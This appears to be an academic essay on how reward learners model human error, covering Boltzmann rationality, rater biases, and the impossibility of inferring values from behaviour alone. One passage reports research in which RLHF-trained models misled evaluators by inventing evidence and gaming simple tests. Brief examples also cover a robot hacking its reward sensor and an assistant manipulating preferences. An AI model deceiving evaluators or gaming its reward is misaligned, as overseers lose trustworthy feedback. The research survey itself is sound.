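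In their main experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer. Showing each clip's regret or partial return next to it moved answers towards the quantity shown, in groups of about 40 people. Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. A question about "better decision-making", meant to move answers towards regret, had no significant effect. The right human model therefore depends partly on how the question is worded, as with the planning fallacy.

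The choice between the two models currently matters less for language models, because a rater usually compares two single responses, which the training method treats as clips of one step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a proof that the predominant training method follows from either model when clips are one step long. The two models could give different results if raters compared whole conversations or long sequences of actions.

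### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann model also treats a person's errors as independent of one another, so once the current situation and the reward are known, past actions don't help predict the next one. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who can walk to work by three routes and takes a longer one four days in a row. If the learner already knows that she wants the shortest walk, the Boltzmann model predicts that she will probably take the shortest route on the fifth day, whereas most people would expect her to take the longer route again.

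Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single actions or routes:

probability of a policy ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The person in effect draws one policy, or way of behaving, and keeps to it. Policies with high rewards are more probable, but if she draws one that contains a mistake, she will repeat the mistake. The learner starts with this distribution over policies and updates it by Bayes' rule as she acts.

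Suppose a quarter of commuters habitually take the longer route nine days in ten, and the rest take the shorter one just as often. On the first day, the chance that a random commuter takes the longer route is 30%. If she takes it four days in a row, a learner that allows for habits raises the chance for the fifth day to 90%, while one that treats each day separately leaves it at 30%.

There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network. The network receives the current situation and a string of random numbers, and each string makes it follow a different policy. Training rewards the network for policies that score well and for differences between policies. Laidlaw and Dragan then simulate thousands of games with these policies and train a second network to predict the next action from the earlier ones. This method requires no human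 data if the reward is known.

The new model was tested on records of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model predicted them almost as well as *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to imitate records of other people's games, even though it could adapt only to the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. For example, one player returned to the same position several times and made the same poor move each time. The new model learned to expect that move, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different one.

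Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners on each human model. The partners trained on the new model did consistently better than those trained on the Boltzmann model, but they were tested with a program that imitated people. Giving the partners a memory of their teammate's earlier moves made little difference, which is surprising for a method designed to adapt to individual habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be hard to train.

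In these tests the learner was given the reward, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave inferring unknown rewards to future work. The commuter example shows what might change if the learner had to infer which of two routes she prefers. Suppose three quarters of people form the habit that suits them. Four days on one route would then favour a preference for that route by only 3 to 1, because they mostly reflect a single habit. A learner that treated the four days as independent choices would put the odds at 30 to 1. The better human model would therefore make inferences about her values less certain, even though it makes predictions of her next move more certain.

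### Raters of text

Different people also make the same errors, for example when they rate text. Checking a fact takes more effort than noticing a confident tone, and raters look for shortcuts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score responses from 1 to 5 for overall quality and another to mark specific errors in the same responses. Across 900 responses, a refusal to answer lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

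The error marks were unreliable too. Hosking and colleagues included some responses written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them. A statement's truth doesn't depend on what someone asked, so a poor first impression had apparently affected their judgement of accuracy.

In a second experiment, with 1,500 responses, Hosking and colleagues gave the language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively. For comparison, they checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and they missed more in the assertive responses. They marked more factual errors in the cautious responses than in unmodified ones. The researchers found fewer in the cautious responses, because these were shorter and made fewer claims.

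The assertiveness of responses had a correlation of 0.68 with their overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues note that this doesn't establish the direction of causation, because better responses may sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which was trained with a large amount of human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

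In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model is trained on human approval. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the second, it wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to check it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The question-answering model was trained with a reward model fitted either to judgements of similar arguments or to people's general preferences among chatbot responses.

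| Task and source of training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases while the outputs became barely more correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The trained model selected or invented evidence for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. In the programming task, however, the training used no human ratings. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests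 for each problem, to imitate their evaluators' habits.

After training, evaluators accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers to the reading questions, a result that no positive beta can produce. The evaluators' error rate also changed during training. A human model fitted to their verdicts on the original outputs would have been accurate for those outputs but wrong for the later ones, because training had favoured the kinds of mistakes that evaluators miss.

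The models in both studies are old and small by current standards, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems. Recent work has found other influences on raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Another 2025 study found that raters differ in how they interpret instructions such as choosing the more helpful or harmless response. On this view, human feedback is a kind of survey whose results depend on the questionnaire as well as on people's values.

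Raheja and Pochhi review several replacements that developers have proposed for Bradley-Terry. *Kahneman-Tversky optimization* uses labels of "good" or "bad" on single responses instead of comparisons. It weights the two labels unequally, following a psychological theory that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. *Nash learning from human feedback* handles circular preferences by searching for a policy instead of a single reward. People would prefer this policy's responses at least half the time against any other policy's. If three responses form a circle with equal margins, the policy picks each a third of the time. Raheja and Pochhi also cite a result that when raters want different things, identifying the types of rater requires rankings of at least three responses, because comparisons of two aren't enough.

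None of these methods corrects for raters who trust a confident tone. If a rater labels a wrong answer "good", Kahneman-Tversky optimization still trains the model towards it, and Nash learning favours whichever response people prefer, whatever their reason.

### Predicting choices and inferring values

A human model that predicts behaviour badly when the reward is known is a poor basis for inferring an unknown reward. Laidlaw and Dragan use this argument against the Boltzmann model, and the Overcooked results support it. But predicting behaviour well is not enough to make a model a good basis for inferring reward. Behaviour cloning predicted the Overcooked players slightly better than Laidlaw and Dragan's model did, yet it contains no reward. It can reproduce a player's habits without any information about whether the player wanted to deliver soup quickly or enjoyed walking around the kitchen.

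In the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, too, better prediction and better inference did not always occur together. People trained to judge by partial return gave answers that fitted the partial return model significantly better, yet the rewards learned from those answers led to worse behaviour than the untrained group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the fact that partial return can't always identify the reward. In the spaceship game, training people to use regret did not improve the fit, but the learned rewards led to better behaviour. The groups were small, so the individual results are uncertain. Knox and colleagues' original study remains the best evidence that a more accurate human model leads to more accurate values, but it covers one game in which the researchers had told people what to value.

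A learner trained on ratings of text could get better at predicting the ratings while moving further from what people want. Suppose it learns that raters prefer assertive responses. It can treat assertiveness as something they value, or as something that keeps them from noticing errors. Both interpretations could predict the same ratings, but a system trained on the first would write more assertively, while one trained on the second would try to correct for the tone. Wen and colleagues could tell when evaluators were wrong because they had an answer key. There is no answer key for what a person values, so a learner needs some other basis for treating a choice as a mistake.

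## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal both values and rationality

Even unlimited data about a person's behaviour may not reveal her values. Christiano's 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner can already predict everything she does, so its only task is to find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano thought that even this version of the problem was wide open.

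With a perfectly accurate model of a person, the learner can imitate her, mistakes included. To do better than her, the learner must know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and many different ways of identifying them fit her behaviour equally well. Christiano therefore calls the model of error "the main affair". He thought simple error models were good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people can behave almost rationally, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

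Christiano argued informally that behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's values and their rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) stated this claim mathematically and proved it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### Every reward fits every policy

In this setting, a person acts in an environment whose rules the learner knows. Her reward R assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and her planner p turns R into a policy π, which assigns one action to each situation. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with that planner and reward would follow π exactly.

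Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows a person's whole policy, so it would learn nothing more from watching her. Having the policy specify a single action for each situation is mostly a convenience, because a "situation" can include everything that has happened to her so far.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every reward R and every policy π, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. Their proof, which they call trivial, takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives, so p(R) = π for every R. The theorem implies that even a complete record of a person's behaviour does not, on its own, rule out any reward.

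A woman who always picks cake over salad may like cake better and choose well. She may instead prefer salad on reflection, for her health, but give in to temptation every time. She may even dislike cake and consistently choose the option she likes less. Even a lifetime record of these choices would give a learner no grounds for favouring one explanation over the others.

The gap is visible in Bayes' rule. If the planner is unknown, the likelihood of a policy given a reward is an average over all the planners she might have:

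P(π given R) = sum over planners p of P(π given R and p) × P(p)

The last factor is the learner's belief about her planner before seeing her act. Without this belief, the likelihood cannot be calculated, so the learner cannot update. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of the is-ought problem, David Hume's point that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without a further assumption connecting them. Here the facts are her behaviour, and the "ought" is the reward an assistant should pursue for her.

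### More environments do not help

Researchers already knew that behaviour can leave a reward undetermined. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast their result with two ambiguities that Amin and Singh described in 2016. One concerns only the scale and zero point of the reward and is usually harmless, as in the Boltzmann model.

The other ambiguity arises when different values would lead to the same choice in the person's environment. If the cheapest flight on a route is also the fastest, a traveller who always takes it might care about money or about time. The learner can tell which by watching her choose on a route where the cheapest flight is slower. In general, the learner can remove this ambiguity by observing optimal behaviour across a class of environments that contains all possible dynamics.

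That remedy only works if the traveller chooses optimally. Suppose she takes the cheap, slow flight on the second route. She may care about money, or she may care about time and underestimate how long stopovers take. A third route, with the total travel time printed in large type, might count against that particular bias, but her choices would still fit a preference for speed under another planner. The learner can treat all the routes as situations in one large environment, so her behaviour across them is a single policy, and every reward fits that policy under some planner.

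*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites the result as a difficulty for learning from demonstrations. The same difficulty applies to comparisons and direct answers, because picking a clip or replying to a question is also an action and therefore part of the policy the learner has to explain.

### Three degenerate explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that are compatible with any policy. They call these pairs degenerate because the pairs reproduce the behaviour without explaining it. The table applies them to the woman who picks cake.

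| Planner | Reward | Why she picks cake | What an assistant with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her actual policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She just does, and doesn't care what she eats | It has no reason to do anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picking cake is worth 1 and picking salad 0 | Have her go on exactly as she is |
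| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picking cake is worth −1 and picking salad 0 | Have her eat salad, and stop her doing anything else she normally does |

The greedy pair looks sensible in this one example, where it just means that she likes cake, but it becomes absurd when the learner applies it to the rest of her life. It also gives her a reward of 1 for missing her train and for mistyping her password, because she does those things. It implies that she has never made a mistake. The indifferent pair implies this too, because no action can be worse than another if every outcome is worth 0. The anti-greedy pair implies that everything she has ever done was a mistake.

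The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair turned upside down, and any other pair can be turned upside down in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that treats each reward as if it were the opposite one, so −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with a policy, then (−p, −R) is too, because the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Even if a learner found a person's true reward and planner, a second explanation would fit their choices equally well. In it, the person wants the opposite of what they actually want, but pursues it so badly that they make the same choices. The Boltzmann model has this problem too, because its predictions depend on beta multiplied by the reward, and negating both leaves the product unchanged. Learners rule out the second explanation by assuming that beta is positive. This assumption is sensible, but no amount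 of data on the person's choices could confirm it.

### How badly an assistant could do

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant unsure of the woman's reward cannot find a cautious course of action that is fairly good whatever she wants. They use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a paper about agents whose reward signal may be wrong. One example is a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's flawed behaviour as the same kind of corrupted signal, because it is a distorted version of the policy that would serve that person best.

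The theorem concerns *regret*, which here means how much less true reward an agent collects than it would have if it had known the true reward function. If there are no limits on how the observed reward can be corrupted, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

Suppose an assistant chooses the woman's dessert on ten evenings. Either cake is worth 1 to her and salad 0, or the reverse. If the assistant serves cake on k evenings and salad on the rest, its regret is 10 − k if she prefers cake and k if she prefers salad. These add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5. The best the assistant can guarantee is therefore a regret of 5, half the worst possible, by serving each dessert five times.

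Everitt and colleagues prove the general case in the same way. They pair each possible true reward R, which lies between 0 and 1, with 1 − R, and adjust the corruption so that both produce the same readings. The agent cannot tell the two cases apart, so it behaves identically in both, and any reward it gains in one it loses in the other. In their example, the robot could leave the shower and bake cakes instead, but its readings are also consistent with the cake reading being corrupt, in which case it should have stayed in the shower. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem, illustrated by an agent that can move between two states, either of which might be the valuable one. The agent can do no better than alternate between them, so it loses half the attainable value under each hypothesis.

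This bound describes the worst case, so it does not imply that an assistant will probably do badly. But an assistant can limit its regret to half the maximum only by hedging, for example by serving cake and salad on alternate evenings. If it settled on one reward and served cake every evening, it would risk the full regret of 10. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe the potential regret from acting on an inferred reward as near-maximal.

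An assistant that can influence the woman has a further problem. Suppose it shows her a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product. In one compatible pair, she is fully rational and wanted the product, while in another her wants are unchanged and the advertisement made her act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant may gain, by its own calculation, from changing her behaviour even if it gives the first pair only a small probability, because it can choose to make her want something very easy to supply.

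### Why simplicity does not help

Neither theorem is surprising on its own. Everitt and colleagues say so of theirs, because if every corruption is possible, the reading has no connection with the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem likewise allows planners that nobody would take seriously. Researchers in other parts of machine learning generally get around similar results by preferring simple explanations. For example, infinitely many curves pass through a set of data points, but preferring smooth ones usually gives good predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, is not enough to infer values from behaviour.

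They measure the simplicity of an object by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of the woman's behaviour is a million bits long. Any program that outputs a compatible planner and reward can also reproduce her behaviour if we add a few instructions to apply the planner to the reward, so that program can't be much shorter than a million bits.

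The degenerate pairs are only slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair, whatever that pair is. Besides the million-bit program, the indifferent planner needs only an instruction to ignore the reward and run that program, and the zero reward takes almost no space. The greedy pair needs a loop that finds the action with the highest reward and a rule that assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the program would do. If these additions take 200 bits, each degenerate pair is at most 1,000,200 bits long.

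Turning (p, R) into its mirror image, (−p, −R), takes only two minus signs, however complicated p and R are. A learner that found the woman's true values by looking for simple explanations would also find an explanation of almost the same length that gives her exactly the opposite values.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones might rule out the greedy planner, which runs the whole program for her behaviour once for every action it considers, but the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the other two pairs can be made fast if the planner may read the code that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone fails because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone fails because the greedy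 planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and the reward to be of comparable complexity would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

The compatibility results need no assumption about simplicity, but the results about program length depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the woman's true planner and reward have the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely long code. Occam's razor would then select the true pair. The length of the shortest program for a given pair differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open question.

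Armstrong and Mindermann deal with this by defining a language as *c-reasonable* if converting any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own mirror image, never adds more than c bits. It follows almost directly that, in such a language, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair, and every pair is within c bits of its mirror image. The substantive claim is that ordinary languages meet the definition with a small c. The argument for this is informal but strong, since the conversions use simple operations such as a loop, a comparison and a change of sign.

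A small difference in length can still matter, because in the most common form of simplicity prior each additional bit halves an explanation's probability. If the mirror image of the woman's true values happened to need ten more bits, the prior would favour the true values by about a thousand to one. But this would be luck, because a program that maximises a reward and one that minimises a penalty are about equally short, and which is shorter depends on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with her.

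Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any *reasonable* pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about when people are being rational, is considerably more complex than the degenerate pairs. If this is true, Occam's razor would count against the right answer as well as failing to favour it. They cannot prove the conjecture, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and finding one would already come close to solving the problem.

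Human bias is intricate, which is part of the case against using simplicity to separate values from rationality. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair of values and rationality has to specify how large this bias is for each product and person, and do the same for every other bias. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a person's behaviour already contains all these effects, and any program that reproduces the behaviour has to produce them too. The shortest such program might even work by computing what the person wants and then distorting it. The reasonable pair would then be about as short as any, and the degenerate pairs would contain a copy of it.

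Armstrong and Mindermann recognise that the conjecture requires information that is not in the policy, and they argue that judgements of rationality contain a lot of it. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. How someone divides the woman's behaviour into values and mistakes therefore reflects their culture and history. This is better evidence, but it also suggests that there may be no single reasonable pair of values and rationality to find.

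They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without success. They call this indicative but not a proof. The same could once have been said of physics. The argument also seems to carry over to physics, since a law that simply lists everything that happens would "explain" the history of the universe, and yet physicists trust simplicity. But a physicist can check a theory against new observations, and so can a learner that only has to predict what the woman will do. An assistant has to act on the reward, which is one half of the explanation, and no observation of her behaviour tests that half separately.

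If the conjecture were false, Occam's razor might lead the learner to something close to the reasonable pair, but that pair's mirror image would still have nearly the same length.

### Speech and the brain

Asking the woman what she values does not solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour and has more than one explanation. If she says, "I wish I ate more salad", she may value salad and lack willpower, or she may value cake and like to sound health-conscious. To treat her statement as evidence about her values, the learner must assume that she knows what she wants and reports it honestly, which is an assumption about her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

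Knowledge of how her brain works is a more serious challenge, because the theorem concerns only which action she takes in each situation, and two different computations can produce the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example themselves. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he had that pair. She calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and has judged from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and both lead her to call.

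Someone who could read Alice's program could tell these apart. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But this relies on the program having a variable called "chance of winning" that actually stands for her chance of winning. A brain has no such labels, so even a neuroscientist who could trace every signal in Alice's head would still need some principle for deciding which signals amount to wanting something.

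In practice, Alice's friends would find out what she wanted by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards. If she folded strong hands to him, they would conclude that she was not trying to win money. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that her friends would be relying on many assumptions about people to interpret her play.

### Normative assumptions

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues observe in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people routinely infer what others are trying to do, even when the attempt fails. This ability is the best evidence that values can be separated from rationality at all. For example, someone who sees a man pull repeatedly at a door marked "push" doesn't conclude that he enjoys pulling at doors. People also often agree with one another in these judgements.

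Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers as well. If people reach similar conclusions about one another's values and mistakes, they must share assumptions that go beyond observation and simplicity. These *normative assumptions*, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour, and observation cannot establish them. One might be that people seldom want the opposite of what they spend their lives pursuing, which rules out the mirror image. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, an essay that builds on the theorem, distinguishes the habit of seeing preferences in other people, in order to find out what they want and satisfy it, from the habit of treating them as rational in order to predict them.

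People's agreement shows that they share assumptions, but not that those assumptions are correct, and the studies of different cultures suggest that they share them only partly. Still, the reply changes what the theorem means for a designer. A learner may be able to infer values, but only if the designer supplies part of the answer, and collecting more behaviour cannot replace that part.

Every human model described so far consists of one or more normative assumptions in this sense. The Boltzmann model assumes that better options are always more probable, and the regret model assumes that people recognise the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption, because it leaves out bias, and simplicity too weak. They hope that a modest assumption between the two would let a learner infer the rest from data, and several algorithms now attempt this.

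Nobody knows how modest the assumptions can be. Excluding the three degenerate pairs by name would take only a line or two of code, but slightly altered versions would remain, such as a pair whose planner is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends. A designer who kept excluding such pairs one at a time could end up specifying the reasonable pair by hand.

A more ambitious idea is to define rationality by what human minds evolved to do. Many apparent biases might be good uses of limited brainpower in our ancestors' environments, which would give the learner a principled planner. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution. Christiano similarly says that if there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, it is most likely reproductive success, which is not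 what people want an assistant to pursue.

### The same problem in economics

Economists faced this problem earlier, because they use choices to judge which policies make people better off. Their traditional method, *revealed preference*, solves it by assuming that people plan perfectly, so whatever a person chooses is best for her. Köszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* that even this assumption is not enough to infer values from choices.

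In their example, a person always chooses cake over a painful death. If we assume only that she is rational, her choices cannot rule out that she would be happiest if someone imposed a painful death on her without asking. Her preferences might depend on whether she has a choice, so that she likes death when it is the only option but prefers cake when both are available. Asking her to choose between a menu with only death on it and a menu with only cake does not help, because both are available in that choice too. The example is deliberately silly, but milder versions are realistic. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* lists guilt, pride and the strain of making complex decisions as reasons people might care about choosing for themselves.

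This gap differs from the one Armstrong and Mindermann found, because the economist has already assumed that the person never errs. Köszegi and Rabin conclude that anyone who makes claims about welfare relies on some assumption that choices cannot test. They see no reason to always assume that people don't make mistakes.

Suppose a woman has watched a fair coin land heads six times in a row and can now bet on the next flip. A correct bet on tails wins a dollar with a probability of 45%, and a correct bet on heads wins a dollar with a probability of 55%. Heads is the better bet, with an overall chance of winning of 27.5% against 22.5%, but she bets on tails. If her liking for money doesn't depend on how coins land, she must believe that tails is more likely, which is false. This is the *gambler's fallacy*, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

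Once the economist knows that she wrongly expects a streak to end, her other choices can show what she prefers. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she asks for the reverse. Each time she assigns blueberries to the outcome she wrongly thinks is more likely, so she prefers blueberries. An economist who did not allow for mistakes would have to say that she enjoys betting on change, and could infer nothing about berries. The inference depends on an assumption about money that almost everyone would accept.

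Köszegi and Rabin also describe a case that such assumptions cannot settle. A pregnant woman plans to give birth without anaesthetic and predicts that she will, but asks for it during labour. Her prediction was wrong, so she made some kind of mistake. If she failed to imagine the pain beforehand, her later choice serves her better. If she overestimated her self-control, her earlier choice does, and a helper should have held her to it. Both theories fit her behaviour equally well, but they imply opposite actions. Köszegi and Rabin reply that economists can look for other behaviour about which the theories make different predictions. This works if the candidates are a few natural theories of error, but it would not work if they included every possible planner, because some planner always fits.

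Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference* (2009), instead do without a theory of mistakes. Under their criterion, roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. The criterion requires only data on choices, whatever model best explains them, and it never contradicts a choice that the person makes consistently. If her choices conflict, it leaves the options unranked, so it doesn't determine which choice was better for the woman in labour, who chose differently at different times. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the criterion doesn't settle every question, and they leave room for refinements.

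An assistant that used the criterion would not risk mistaking a person's values for errors, but it also could not correct an error that the person makes every time. If the woman who always picks cake regrets it after every meal, the criterion still ranks cake above salad.

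## What happens when a biased person is modelled as merely noisy

Most reward learners separate values from mistakes by assuming that mistakes are random. If a person's mistakes consistently favour one answer, such a learner treats them as evidence of what she wants. When the bias is strong enough, the learner infers the opposite of her real preference.

Suppose flight A is better for the traveller than flight B by 1, but a "last seats" banner adds 2 to how good B looks. B then looks better by 1. If she otherwise chooses as the Boltzmann model predicts, with a beta of 1, she picks A 27% of the time. A learner that uses the same model but ignores the banner infers from this rate that B is better for her by 1, when A is actually better by 1.

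More answers make the error worse. Suppose the learner considers only two possibilities, that A is better by 1 or that B is better by 1, and starts at 50% for each. It assumes she would pick A 73% of the time if A were better and 27% of the time if B were. Each choice of B therefore multiplies the odds in favour of B by 2.7, and each choice of A divides them by 2.7. On average, 20 answers contain about 9.2 more choices of B than of A, which puts the odds at about 10,000 to 1 for B, the wrong flight. Fewer than one in a hundred sets of 20 answers would contain a majority for A. A learner that allowed for the banner would typically put the odds at about 240 to 1 for A after the same 20 answers.

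### Where belief settles as answers accumulate

The direction in which the learner's belief moves depends on the KL divergence between the person's real answers and the answers that each possible reward predicts:

KL divergence = sum over the possible answers of (real frequency × log(real frequency / predicted probability))

If the learner assumes that B is better by 1, it predicts the traveller's choices exactly, so the divergence is 0. If it assumes the true reward, that A is better by 1, the divergence is 0.46. The true reward fits worse because the learner combines it with a wrong model of how she errs.

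The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) briefly derive the general result. As answers accumulate, the average log-probability that a reward gives to them approaches a constant, the same for every reward, minus that reward's KL divergence. The reward with the smallest divergence therefore eventually makes the observed answers most probable. The odds between two rewards grow roughly as exp(number of answers × difference in divergence). For the two flights and 20 answers, this is exp(20 × 0.46), or about 10,000.

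Statisticians proved this long before anyone applied it to reward learning. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, examined what happens to Bayesian beliefs when no setting of the model is true. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that a learner that picks the setting under which the data are most probable still approaches a definite limit, which may or may not give the correct value of the quantity of interest. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the Bayesian result to much more flexible models, where belief gathers around the best-fitting possibilities that the prior allows. A prior that favours the true reward without ruling out the others therefore can't protect the learner for long.

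The learner's belief may never settle on one reward. Berk showed that it can end up confined to a set of several possibilities without converging on a distribution over them. Suppose the banner adds only 1 to B's apparent value, so the traveller picks each flight half the time. The learner's two candidate rewards then fit equally badly, and its odds between them depend on which flight has been picked more often. After 100 answers, one flight typically leads by about eight picks, which is enough for odds of 3,000 to 1. Chance alone determines which reward the odds favour, and the favoured reward will change repeatedly as more answers arrive.

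With several comparisons, even the best-fitting reward may not fit well. Suppose A is worth 1 to the traveller, and B and C are worth 0. B carries the label "cheaper than A" only when it is shown next to A, and the label adds 2 to B's apparent value. She picks B over A 73% of the time, A over C 73% of the time, and B over C half the time. No three reward values produce this pattern under the Boltzmann model. If the learner asks about each pair equally often, it infers that B is worth 0.32 more than A, and A 0.32 more than C.

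| Comparison | Real frequency | Prediction of the best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 73% | 58% |
| A over C | 73% | 58% |
| B over C | 50% | 65% |

The result also depends on which questions the learner asks. It infers all three values correctly if it never shows A next to B, but ranks A last if it never shows A next to C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes the same dependence in a model of people who don't examine every option fully. The fitted reward depends as much on which pairs they compare, and how often, as on their values. In one example with three items, the learned ranking places another item above the one that is best on reflection.

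A ranking can be wrong even when every answer is accurate. *AnyRank* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry formula to rank three robot policies by comparing their scores on single runs. One policy scores 1 in 30% of its runs and 0 in the rest, another scores 1 in 70% of its runs, and a third averages 0.85 with little variation. The third is best on average, but it loses to the second in the 70% of comparisons where the second scores 1. The formula therefore ranks the second policy first, and more runs increase the statistical confidence in that ranking. The error arises because the learner treats each comparison as a noisy report of which policy is better, when it records only which run was better.

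### Why confidence is no warning

After 2,000 answers about the two flights, the learner's estimate of the gap is −1, give or take 0.05. A traveller who preferred B by 1 and ignored the banner would have given the same pattern of answers, and the learner would have been just as confident. Its confidence depends on how well the answers distinguish one reward from another, assuming the human model is right, and gives no information about whether that assumption is true.

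Statistical corrections can make the margin of error around the best-fitting value more accurate, but they do not correct the value itself if it has the wrong sign. White found that the standard significance tests are invalid when the model is wrong, and derived replacements. The Stanford notes describe a common one, the "sandwich" estimator, which calculates the margin of error partly from how much the data vary instead of from the model alone. For the two flights, it would not change even the margin of error.

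White also proposed tests that detect misspecification from a poor fit between model and data. These could work for the three flights, where every prediction is wrong by 15 percentage points. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares two sets of simulated comparisons. One came from a Bradley-Terry model, and the other used probabilities altered so that no Bradley-Terry model could match them, but with the same closest reward. As the samples grew from 128 to 32,768, the learned rewards approached the same values in both cases, but the predicted probabilities stayed further from the real ones in the altered case. A designer could therefore notice the problem by checking the predictions, but not by checking whether the reward converges.

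With two flights, this check doesn't reveal the error, because the learner correctly predicts that the traveller will pick A 27% of the time. More answers to the same question would keep confirming that prediction. Only different evidence, such as her choices on a page without the banner, could expose the error.

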